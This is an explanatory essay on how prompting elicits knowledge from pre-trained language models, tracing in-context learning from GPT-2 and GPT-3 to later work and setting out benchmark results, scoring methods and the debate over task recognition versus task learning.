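# Prompting as a way to elicit knowledge from pre-trained language models, from GPT-3 to T0

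## What it means to prompt a pre-trained language model

Prompting means getting a language model to carry out a task by giving it text to continue, without training it further for that task. The user writes an instruction, a question or a few solved examples, and the model's continuation serves as the answer. This works even on models trained only to predict text. Researchers have argued since 2019 about why it works and how much of the resulting ability comes from the prompt.

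A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, a program picks one word from this distribution, adds it and runs the model again on the longer text.

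Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 treats the number 940 as one token and 941 as two, which partly explains why such models can make mistakes in arithmetic with long numbers.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, loosely called its weights. These start out random. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage such as "The cat is on the", and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This happens billions of times. No human has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the text. *Foundations of Large Language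 Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervision. Some models learn to fill gaps in a passage instead of continuing it. Today's large models train on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

A model can gain knowledge by learning to predict words, because many words are hard to predict without it. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin add that a model can also learn bias. If it often encounters "The professor said that he" in training, it may come to associate professors with men.

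### From fine-tuning to prompting

Before prompting became common, the usual way to adapt a pre-trained model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset so that its weights change. The dataset might contain sentences paired with their translations, or film reviews with labels. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. For some tasks, such as critiquing a short story, a dataset that large is hard to collect. A model fine-tuned on narrow data can also learn accidental regularities in the examples, so that its test score overstates its real ability.

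A prompt replaces the dataset with a piece of text. Suppose the task is to turn French words into English. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved example:

```
Translate French to English:
fromage =>
```

A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, known as a demonstration:

```
Translate French to English:
loutre de mer => sea otter
fromage =>
```

A few-shot prompt adds several:

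```
Translate French to English:
loutre de mer => sea otter
menthe poivrée => peppermint
girafe en peluche => plush giraffe
fromage =>
```

In each case the model does what it did throughout pre-training and predicts the next token. If all goes well, that token is "cheese".

The same word pairs could also be used for fine-tuning. *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture by Lapata at the University of Edinburgh, compares the two procedures. In fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the model's weights after the sea otter example, again after the peppermint example, and so on, and the finished model keeps these changes in every later use. In prompting, the pairs appear together in the input and the weights stay the same. A different prompt changes the text on which the model conditions its prediction, and therefore the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes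 on the way to an answer. The pairs no longer influence the model once they are removed from the prompt.

Classification can be turned into next-token prediction. To test whether a sentence is favourable, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

Brown and colleagues use the term "in-context learning" for the improvement that comes from text in the prompt. In a footnote, they leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training. They also use the footnote to clarify "zero-shot", which earlier work had applied to any test without weight updates, even when the prompt contained demonstrations. In what is now standard usage, the number of "shots" is the number of demonstrations.

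A prompt can convey a task through instructions or demonstrations. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) observe in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that most prompts now describe what the user wants, partly because demonstrations of long tasks take a lot of work to write. They also compare the two in a toy problem, where the task is a hidden list of five numbers and each demonstration gives a noisy clue to them. For an ideal statistical predictor, a very precise description that always concerns the right task is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description concerns some other task, it is worth fewer than five before any demonstrations arrive. These figures do not transfer to real prompts, because the precision of a natural-language instruction can't be measured in this way, but they do suggest that demonstrations are useful even alongside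 a detailed instruction because they help confirm that it applies.

### Why predicting text could teach tasks

The usual explanation for why a text predictor can translate comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which presented GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The paper describes learning a single task as estimating p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A system for many tasks must also take account of which task is wanted, so it must estimate p(output | input, task). The task, input and output can all be written in ordinary language as one string, such as a request to translate into French, followed by an English text and its French version. A model that predicts the whole string well has to translate when it reaches the last part.

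Supervised training would score the model only on the French part of the string, while text prediction scores it on every part, including the French. A model that predicted the entire string as well as possible would therefore also predict the translation as well as possible. Training may not get the model near that point, however. In preliminary experiments with neatly arranged strings, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than under explicit supervision.

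Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model will learn tasks from their scattered appearances in ordinary text, because doing so improves its predictions. They found stray translations throughout GPT-2's training data, about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In one, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" remarks that it is somewhat better in French, "parfum". In another, a news item quotes a Canadian politician in French and then gives the English. Nobody had marked these passages as translation exercises, which is why later authors call this implicit multitask learning.

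GPT-2 was a first test of the idea, and its results were modest. With pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt, it scored 11.5 when translating into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations that runs from 0 to 100. The best system trained without translated pairs had reached 33.5. When translating into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing words one by one using an automatically built dictionary. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. It did better when translating into English, the language of most of its training data. These results don't prove that GPT-2 learned to translate from the stray translations in that data, since Radford and colleagues did not train a second model without them.

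Their summarization test isolates the effect of the prompt more directly. They ended each news article with "TL;DR:", which internet users put before a short version of a long post. Without that cue, the summaries lost 6.4 points on the average score. Even with the cue, the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. The prompt could therefore switch the model towards summarizing without making it good at the task.

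Models may learn some tasks from explicit examples in their pre-training text. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that a website listing trivia questions with their answers is, in effect, a labelled dataset. They suspect that such supervision accounts for much of what models can do without demonstrations. Jurafsky and Martin similarly say that a question followed by "A:" draws out an answer because the training text contains many FAQ lists.

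### Facts, skills and formats

"What the model already had" can mean a fact, a skill or a format, and the question-answering test in the GPT-2 paper required all three. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, GPT-2 answered "Charles Darwin" with a probability of 83 per cent. This required the fact that links the book to its author. It also required the skill of working out what kind of answer a question calls for, even when the question is new to the model. The format mattered because the test counted only short answers that matched the expected wording. Radford and colleagues put example questions and answers into the prompt to help GPT-2 infer this short style. Such examples can show that a name is enough, but they don't supply the author of some other book.

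A model can give the right kind of answer, at the right length, and still be wrong. When asked which US state forms the western boundary of Montana, GPT-2 answered "Montana", which is a US state and a brief answer, but incorrect. It got 4.1 per cent of the questions right over the whole test. The opposite failure is easier to miss. A model that has learned a fact but states it within a long paragraph may score zero on a test that accepts only exact matches.

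A pre-trained model can also hold a fact that it does not reliably produce when it always outputs its most probable next token. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) calls this latent knowledge and examines it using pairs of medical terms and their catalogue codes. The models acquired latent pairs fastest in fine-tuning. The same term could be latent in one model and unknown to another.

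A model usually needs only a few examples to learn that answers should begin "The answer is", but far more to get better at finding the answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that the first rapid gains in training may be gains in format alone, and recommends scoring only the tokens that carry the answer. Similarly, when demonstrations in a prompt raise a model's score, they may only have shown it the format.

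### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation means getting a model to show knowledge or skill that its weights already hold. Donoway and colleagues contrast it with teaching, in which the model gains predictive structure that it lacked. They are writing about fine-tuning, but the distinction also applies to prompts, except that what a prompt teaches lasts only while the prompt is in the model's context.

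One explanation for why elicitation can take few examples is that the model only has to learn which of its existing abilities to apply. For instance, the question "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable answers, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". A model may be able to give any of them but can't tell from the question which one the user wants. One example settles this. If a task has *m* equally likely readings and an example fits only one of them, the example removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty, or three bits when there are eight readings.

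Fine-tuning experiments support this. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had a capability, a few bits of information, in many cases from a single training example, could unlock a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters seem unlikely to store a whole new skill. Both findings come from changing weights, so they are an analogy for prompting rather than direct evidence about it.

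A model that fails a zero-shot prompt may lack the ability being tested, or may have it but need a better prompt, and we can't tell which from the wrong answer alone. This matters for safety testing, because a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has yet prompted correctly poses a different risk from a model without that ability.

Success is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show how much the model already knew. In the few-shot French prompt, the examples for sea otter, peppermint and plush giraffe don't indicate what "fromage" means, so the link to "cheese" must come from the weights. If the examples had instead paired French words with invented ones according to some rule, a correct continuation would have depended on information that only the prompt could supply. Most real prompts fall somewhere between these extremes.

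The main evidence comes from two models. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI tested it without fine-tuning and specified each task only in the prompt. T0, which Sanh and colleagues presented in 2021, is much smaller, with 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a wide range of tasks written as prompts, then tested it on kinds of tasks they had kept out of that training.

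## How GPT-3 was prompted and what it could do

Brown and colleagues trained eight language models of the same basic design, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, the largest of which is GPT-3. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens. Of these, 60 per cent came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22 per cent from an enlarged version of the collection of Reddit-linked web pages used to train GPT-2, and the rest from books and English-language Wikipedia.

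*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah et al., 2026) describes how far OpenAI's later models have surpassed GPT-3's 2020 results. GPT-4 scored among the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam in 2023. GPT-5.4 can process about a million tokens at once, roughly 500 times as many as GPT-3, and can search the internet and operate a computer. However, these later models were further trained to follow instructions, which makes it harder to tell what a prompt contributes. GPT-3 was a base model, so its results show the effect of prompting more directly.

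### Building a prompt

GPT-3's context window, the most text it can process at once, is 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words. The instruction, the demonstrations, the test item and the answer all have to fit inside it.

For each test item, a program drew a number of examples, K, at random from the task's training set. This is the labelled data that other researchers would have used for fine-tuning. The program wrote the examples out with their correct answers, put one or two line breaks between them, and added the test item at the end with its answer missing. Some prompts also contained an instruction. In one task, the model had to remove stray symbols from a word. With invented examples and a K of 2, the prompt would look like this:

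```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
g.a!r/d e.n = garden
w!i.n/t e!r = winter
p/l.a!n e.t =
```

In the real test, K, the number of demonstrations in the prompt, was 100. It was typically between 10 and 100, depending largely on the length of the examples. Translation prompts had 64 sentence pairs, while prompts for QuAC, where every example includes a long passage, had only 5. Because the program usually drew new demonstrations for each test item, an unlucky set could affect only one answer.

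More demonstrations usually helped, but not always. When a task had a separate development set (labelled examples for tuning a method before the final test), Brown and colleagues used it to choose the best of a few values of K, the number of demonstrations. Few-shot scores on these tasks therefore depend on somewhat more labelled data than the prompt contains.

Some GPT-3 prompts imitate a document in which correct answers would naturally appear. The prompt for one pronoun test opens with the title "Final Exam with Answer Key". GPT-3 predicts how a text will continue, and the likeliest continuation after such a title is a correct answer. For tasks with two possible labels, the researchers replaced codes such as 0 and 1 with words such as "False" and "True", which are closer to how people answer questions in ordinary text.

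For tasks that required free text, such as translation, the program used beam search. At each step it kept the four most probable partial answers and extended all of them, instead of choosing only the single most probable next token. It then compared the finished answer with a reference answer. Some tests accepted only an exact match, while others used BLEU or F1, which give partial credit for overlapping words on a scale from 0 to 100.

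### Choosing between answers by probability

On most multiple-choice tests, a program attached each option to the prompt in turn, computed the probability that GPT-3 assigned to it, and took the best-scoring option as the model's choice, so GPT-3 did not have to write anything. In one question from ARC, a set of school science questions, George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them, and the options are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion.

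The probabilities of options of different lengths are not directly comparable, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and every extra token makes it smaller. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and another has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.30 given the text before it. The longer option has a total probability of 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.027, so it ranks below the shorter one even though each of its tokens was more predictable. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the likelihood per token, which in this example would rank the longer option first, at 0.30 against 0.10.

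Length is not the only thing that distorts the comparison. Some words are common after any question, whatever it asks. On three datasets the researchers therefore divided the probability of each option by its probability after a generic cue:

```
P(completion | context) / P(completion | "Answer:")
```

The completion is the option, and the context is the full prompt with the question. The ratio measures how much the question raises the option's probability above its usual level.

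The division can change the choice. As an invented example, suppose the question is "What does a camel store in its hump?" and the options are "water" and "fat", each a single token.

| | "water" | "fat" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the question | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Probability after "Answer:" alone | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 50 | 120 |

The model gives "water" the highest probability, but "water" is a common word and fairly probable as an answer to any question. Adding the question makes "water" 50 times as probable and "fat" 120 times as probable, so choosing by the ratio gives "fat", the correct answer.

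This method can overrate odd phrases. A phrase that almost never follows "Answer:" has a tiny denominator, so a slight boost from the question can give it a high ratio. Brown and colleagues used the method only on ARC, OpenBookQA (another set of science questions) and RACE (reading comprehension from English exams), because it raised scores on those datasets' development sets. This choice was another way labelled data shaped the results.

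The Winograd test measures whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The researchers turned it into text prediction, without asking GPT-3 a question. In one item, Grace is happy to trade her sweater for someone's jacket because she thinks that it "looks dowdy on her". The researchers replaced "it" with "the sweater" in one version and "the jacket" in another, then checked which version made the ending more probable. GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent with no demonstrations, 89.7 per cent with one and 88.6 per cent with several. Demonstrations made almost no difference, perhaps because the method already presented the task as ordinary text.

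### Demonstrations that convey a format

The benefit of demonstrations is easier to see in LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. The passages are chosen so that a reader needs the wider context to guess that word. In one, a woman with a torch tells Chris that there is a step cut in the rock, then holds the torch higher and adds that there is "more than a". The missing word is "step".

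The answer in this test is always the last word of the sentence, but nothing in the passage indicates this to a text predictor. The woman could equally have gone on to say "more than a few steps", so the model gives some probability to words like "few", which are reasonable continuations but wrong answers. Earlier researchers had dealt with this problem by banning a list of common words.

GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent zero-shot, above the previous record of 68 per cent. For the one-shot and few-shot settings, Brown and colleagues replaced the last word with a blank and put an arrow and the answer after it. One demonstration reads "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank, an arrow and "Bob". With 15 such demonstrations, accuracy rose to 86.4 per cent. With only one, it fell to 72.5 per cent, and one-shot accuracy was lower than zero-shot accuracy at all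 eight model sizes. The researchers suggest that the models needed several examples to recognize the pattern.

The fifteen demonstrations show that the answer is exactly one word long, which rules out "few", but their passages are unrelated to the new one and so cannot supply its missing word. The zero-shot prompt lacked both the blank and the demonstrations, so the comparison does not fully separate their effects. But performance fell with one demonstration, which suggests that the new layout would not have helped by itself.

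HellaSwag asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, which is closer to what a language model does in pre-training. GPT-3 scored 78.9 per cent on it with no demonstrations and 79.3 per cent with 20. StoryCloze also asks for the ending of a story, but there 70 demonstrations raised the score from 83.2 to 87.7 per cent, so a task's resemblance to ordinary text does not fully explain how much demonstrations help.

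Demonstrations can also show the model what genre to write in. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a proposed news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. They solved this by prompting it with three complete news articles, followed by the title and subtitle of a new one. GPT-3 then produced articles of about 200 words. About 80 American readers tried to tell these from human-written articles and were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Readers identified articles from a deliberately bad model 86 per cent of the time.

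### Factual questions and translation

In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions without consulting documents, so the facts have to come from its weights. The table shows GPT-3's results on three such tests and its BLEU scores for translation.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
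| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3's zero-shot score beat the 60.5 per cent reached by the best closed-book model fine-tuned for the test. With one demonstration, GPT-3 matched a fine-tuned system that could search an index of 21 million documents.

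On the other two tests, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, however, GPT-3 answered only about one question in seven correctly without demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations, its score doubled on Natural Questions and nearly tripled on WebQuestions. The demonstrations were other questions with their answers, so most of the additional correct answers must have drawn on facts already stored in the model's weights.

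Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations let the model adapt. The answer keys of two other datasets show how much style can matter. For a question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, TriviaQA accepts more than a dozen variants of Marcel Duchamp's name, including his pseudonym R. Mutt. A Natural Questions example asks who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, and its target answer gives the actress's birth name and dates before "Della Reese", so a model could know who played the part and still not produce that string.

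The prompt's format does not explain all of GPT-3's errors. Even with demonstrations, GPT-3 scored lower on Natural Questions than the best fine-tuned closed-book model, which scored 36.6 per cent. Many of the questions ask for fine details from Wikipedia, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions tested the limits of what GPT-3 could store. GPT-3 had been trained on about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, so a fact's presence in the training text evidently did not guarantee that the model could answer a question about it.

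In translation, a single demonstration raised the average score over six language pairs by more than 7 points. GPT-3's training text was 93 per cent English by word count, but the remaining 7 per cent contained far more non-English text than GPT-2 was trained on. Even GPT-3's zero-shot score for translating French into English was nearly double GPT-2's.

The most striking case is translation from Romanian into English, where one example sentence pair raised GPT-3's score from 19.9 to 38.6 and another 63 pairs added less than a point. One pair is not enough to learn Romanian from, so GPT-3 must already have had most of the skill it needed. Some of the improvement may be due to a change of wording, because the zero-shot prompt was phrased as a question, whereas the other prompts put an equals sign between a sentence and its translation.

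The results for smaller models also indicate that GPT-3's zero-shot score understated its ability. A model with 350 million parameters, 500 times fewer than GPT-3, scored 25.5 translating French into English with 64 demonstrations, while GPT-3 scored 21.2 without any. The smaller model is unlikely to have been better at French.

Demonstrations helped much less with translation out of English. English to Romanian reached only 21.0, more than 10 points below earlier systems trained without translated pairs. Brown and colleagues thought the tokenizer may be part of the reason, because they reused it from GPT-2, whose training text was almost all English. GPT-3 beat the best supervised results they could find for French and German into English, but they suspected that stronger systems existed.

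### Arithmetic and scrambled words

Pre-training text contains many translated sentences and trivia questions, so Brown and colleagues created new tests to see how GPT-3 handled less familiar material. For arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each type, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct. The few-shot prompts included 50 solved problems.

| Problem | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
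|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

Few-shot accuracy on subtraction fell similarly, from 98.9 per cent with two digits to 9.9 per cent with five. Oddly, GPT-3 was better at three-digit subtraction (94.2 per cent) than at three-digit addition. It solved 21.3 per cent of problems such as 6 + (4 × 8), although these involve only single digits.

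A person who has mastered column addition can add five-digit numbers almost as reliably as two-digit ones. GPT-3's accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer, so it was not reliably applying a general method. It wasn't simply looking up sums either, since a search of the training text found very few of the three-digit test problems, and the wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

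Including one solved problem in the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's score on three-digit addition. GPT-3 could already solve a third of these problems without an example, and the solved problem did not give the answers to the others. Brown and colleagues conclude that adapting to the task, or at least recognizing it, is important for calculating correctly.

In a stranger set of tests, the researchers took the 10,000 most frequent English words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted them in five ways, and asked GPT-3 for the originals. One version inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters. Another rotated the letters, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab". Two were anagrams that left some of the outer letters in place, and the last spelled the word backwards.

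| Distortion | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Rotated letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters in place | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagram, first and last letters in place | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers gave GPT-3 the same instruction for all five versions, to unscramble the letters, without telling it how they had scrambled them. A demonstration shows the method, so the zero-shot scores may be low partly because the instruction was vague. Still, such puzzles are probably uncommon on the web, and Brown and colleagues thought they were among the tasks where GPT-3 was most likely to be learning from the prompt. They could not rule out that it was recognizing something from its training.

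These puzzles are harder for GPT-3 than they look. Its tokens usually cover a large part of a word, so it has to identify the letters in them before it can rearrange those letters. For the anagrams and rotated words, it also has to search the possible arrangements for one that forms a word.

GPT-3 correctly restored fewer than one in 200 words that had been spelled backwards, even when given 100 examples, and none of the smaller models did better. The task requires no search, only reversing the letters, and the examples should have made this rule clear. GPT-3 either failed to infer the rule or could not apply it, and the scores do not show which.

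Brown and colleagues also tried a few less formal tasks. In one, they defined made-up words and asked GPT-3 to use each in a sentence. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other". The spelling is odd, but the model had put an invented verb into the past tense after a single definition. The prompt clearly supplied the word's meaning, and the grammar came from pre-training.

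GPT-3 also corrected ungrammatical sentences when the prompt paired "poor" English with "good" English. It turned "The patient was died" into "The patient died". But it dropped the word "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house cheap, which changed the meaning. The researchers reported every output from these two trials and didn't retry any prompts, but the few examples illustrate what GPT-3 could do more than they measure it.

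On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 53.7 per cent zero-shot and 65.2 per cent with 20 demonstrations. The average applicant had scored 57 per cent. Questions in this format appear on the web, but choosing the word pair with the right relationship takes more than remembering what the words mean.

### Where demonstrations did not help

GPT-3's worst results came mainly from tasks that require comparing two pieces of text. One is WiC ("Word in Context"), where the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one example, the word is "outfitter". The first sentence is about an outfitter who provided everything for a safari, and the second is about a man who went to a specialist outfitter to buy boots. The expected answer is "no".

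With 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent on WiC's official test, no better than chance, and 55.3 per cent on the development set, only slightly better. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings, and none worked well.

All eight models scored exactly 0 on WiC in the zero-shot setting. WiC is a yes-or-no test, so even random answers would be right about half the time. The models most likely did not answer in the required form. With one demonstration, all eight scored between 48 and 51 per cent. The demonstration apparently showed them the required form but did not help them choose the right answer.

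Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was almost as difficult. ANLI is a set of such problems in three rounds, selected for their difficulty to existing models. Guessing gives a score of about 33 per cent. With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent on the three rounds, while the smaller models stayed close to chance on all of them. GPT-3 showed clear signs of ability only on the third round, where its score was nearly halfway between chance and the 48.3 per cent reached by the best fine-tuned model.

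GPT-3 was weak in a different way on RACE and QuAC, which both test reading comprehension. It did well above chance on RACE, but scored 46.8 per cent on the high-school questions, compared with 90 per cent for the best fine-tuned model. On QuAC, where the model answers a series of questions about a passage, it reached an F1 of 44.3 against a record of 74.4. Demonstrations raised each of these scores by less than 3 points, which suggests that lack of a format was not the main problem.

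A possible explanation, according to Brown and colleagues, is that GPT-3 processes text in only one direction. The model computes the internal representation of each token from that token and the ones before it. Its representation of "outfitter" in the first sentence therefore can't reflect the second sentence or the question, and isn't revised later. A bidirectional model, such as Google's BERT, uses the text on both sides of every word, which could be an advantage when a task requires comparing two sentences or rereading a long passage to give a short answer.

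Fine-tuned BERT-Large, with only about 300 million parameters, scored 69.6 per cent on WiC. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because BERT had been fine-tuned on labelled examples and GPT-3 had not. The researchers did not build a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size for a fair comparison.

Reading from left to right may make comparisons harder for GPT-3, but it doesn't make them impossible, and some evidence suggests it isn't the whole explanation. In CoQA, a conversational reading test, the passage comes before the questions, as in RACE and QuAC, yet GPT-3 reached an F1 of 85.0, within a few points of human performance. It also scored 69.0 per cent on RTE, a two-way test of natural language inference where guessing gives about 50.

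WiC and RTE belong to SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and GPT-3 did well on some of the others. It scored 92.0 per cent on COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event. With 32 demonstrations per task, it averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, ahead of fine-tuned BERT-Large at 69.0 but far behind the record of 89.0. The average hides how much the results varied, since the same prompting method worked very well on COPA but not at all on WiC.

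### The effect of model size

Brown and colleagues averaged the results of 42 tests for each of the eight models. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models gained more from demonstrations. The table gives this gain, the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, for the smallest model, the second largest and GPT-3 itself.

| Test | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
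|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| SAT analogies | −5.1 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Inserted symbols | 0.1 | 26.4 | 58.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.1 | 7.0 | 46.2 |
| WebQuestions | 3.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| French to English | 3.2 | 14.8 | 18.0 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 15.7 | 6.9 |

The smallest model gained little from demonstrations, and on LAMBADA they halved its accuracy. It apparently could not infer the pattern, so the blank and the arrow that helped GPT-3 were only unfamiliar text in its prompt. On the symbol task, larger models also improved faster as the number of demonstrations grew, and a written instruction raised scores further.

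TriviaQA is an exception to this trend. GPT-3 gained less from demonstrations than the 13-billion-parameter model did, largely because its zero-shot score was already much higher, at 64.3 per cent against 41.8. The gain in percentage points is therefore an imperfect measure, since it has to be small when a model can hardly do a task at all and shrinks again when the model can do most of the task without help.

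Brown and colleagues say that the growing gap may mean larger models are better at learning from the prompt. It could also grow because larger models have more ability for a prompt to bring out. In three-digit addition, for instance, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4 per cent with 50 solved problems in its prompt, while GPT-3 scored 34.2 per cent with none. The smaller model may have been worse at using the examples, or simply worse at adding.

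More demonstrations did not always help even the larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 73.0 per cent of two-digit additions after one demonstration but only 55.5 per cent after 50. The model could add two-digit numbers at least as well as the higher score indicates, so the longer prompt elicited less of its ability.

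## The argument that a prompt locates what pre-training taught

Demonstrations raised many of GPT-3's scores, but a higher score doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned a task from them or already knew it. Brown and colleagues describe the possibilities as a spectrum. At one end, the training data contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to one style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. Later researchers call the two ends task recognition and task learning.

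Brown and colleagues suspected that different tasks fall at different points on this spectrum. They write that GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pre-training, although perhaps from text organized very differently from the test. They considered word puzzles and tasks with invented words more likely to be learned from scratch. Even for people, they add, it is unclear which skills are learned from scratch and which come from earlier examples.

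If demonstrations only identify a task, a good instruction should be able to replace them, and more demonstrations should stop helping once the task is clear. The model's score would then depend on what it learned in pre-training, if some prompt can bring that out. If demonstrations teach the task, replacing them with a short instruction should lower the score.

### French without examples

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that GPT-3 often does not learn the task from its demonstrations. Their main example is translation, where a handful of sentence pairs is far too little to learn French from, so the pairs mainly indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. Reynolds and McDonell call this task location.

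If they are right, a prompt without any sentence pairs should do as well, as long as it makes the task equally clear. They tried a bare prompt that only names the two languages:

```
French: fromage
English:
```

The real test used whole sentences. A wordier version announced that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

They measured the results in BLEU. It uses the proportion of words in the model's translation that also occur in a human reference translation, and the same proportion for sequences of two, three and four words. Suppose the reference is "The house is very old" and the model writes "The house is quite old". Four of its five words match, as do two of its four word pairs and one of its three triples, but neither of its two four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the four proportions, takes the fourth root and lowers the result if the translation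 is too short. A single zero would make the product zero, so BLEU first adds up the matches over the entire test set. A good translation loses points if its wording differs from the reference, and a reply in French scores close to zero.

Reynolds and McDonell used Babbage and Curie, two models that OpenAI offered to outside users. They took these to be the versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, though OpenAI had not published the sizes. The table shows the scores OpenAI published, the scores Reynolds and McDonell got when they tried to reproduce them, and the scores for the new prompts.

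| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's format, published | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's format, published | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
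| "French: / English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: / English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the bare prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's format scored 27.9 with ten sentence pairs. Adding ten pairs to the bare prompt raised its score by 0.1 points. The results on Babbage are less clear, since the bare prompt scored 1.6 points lower than OpenAI's format with ten pairs, but the masterful translator prompt scored 1.4 points higher.

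Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score on both models. After looking at the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the models treated the example's content as relevant, as if the new sentence continued the same story. Ten unrelated examples look less like parts of one story, which may be why the score recovered.

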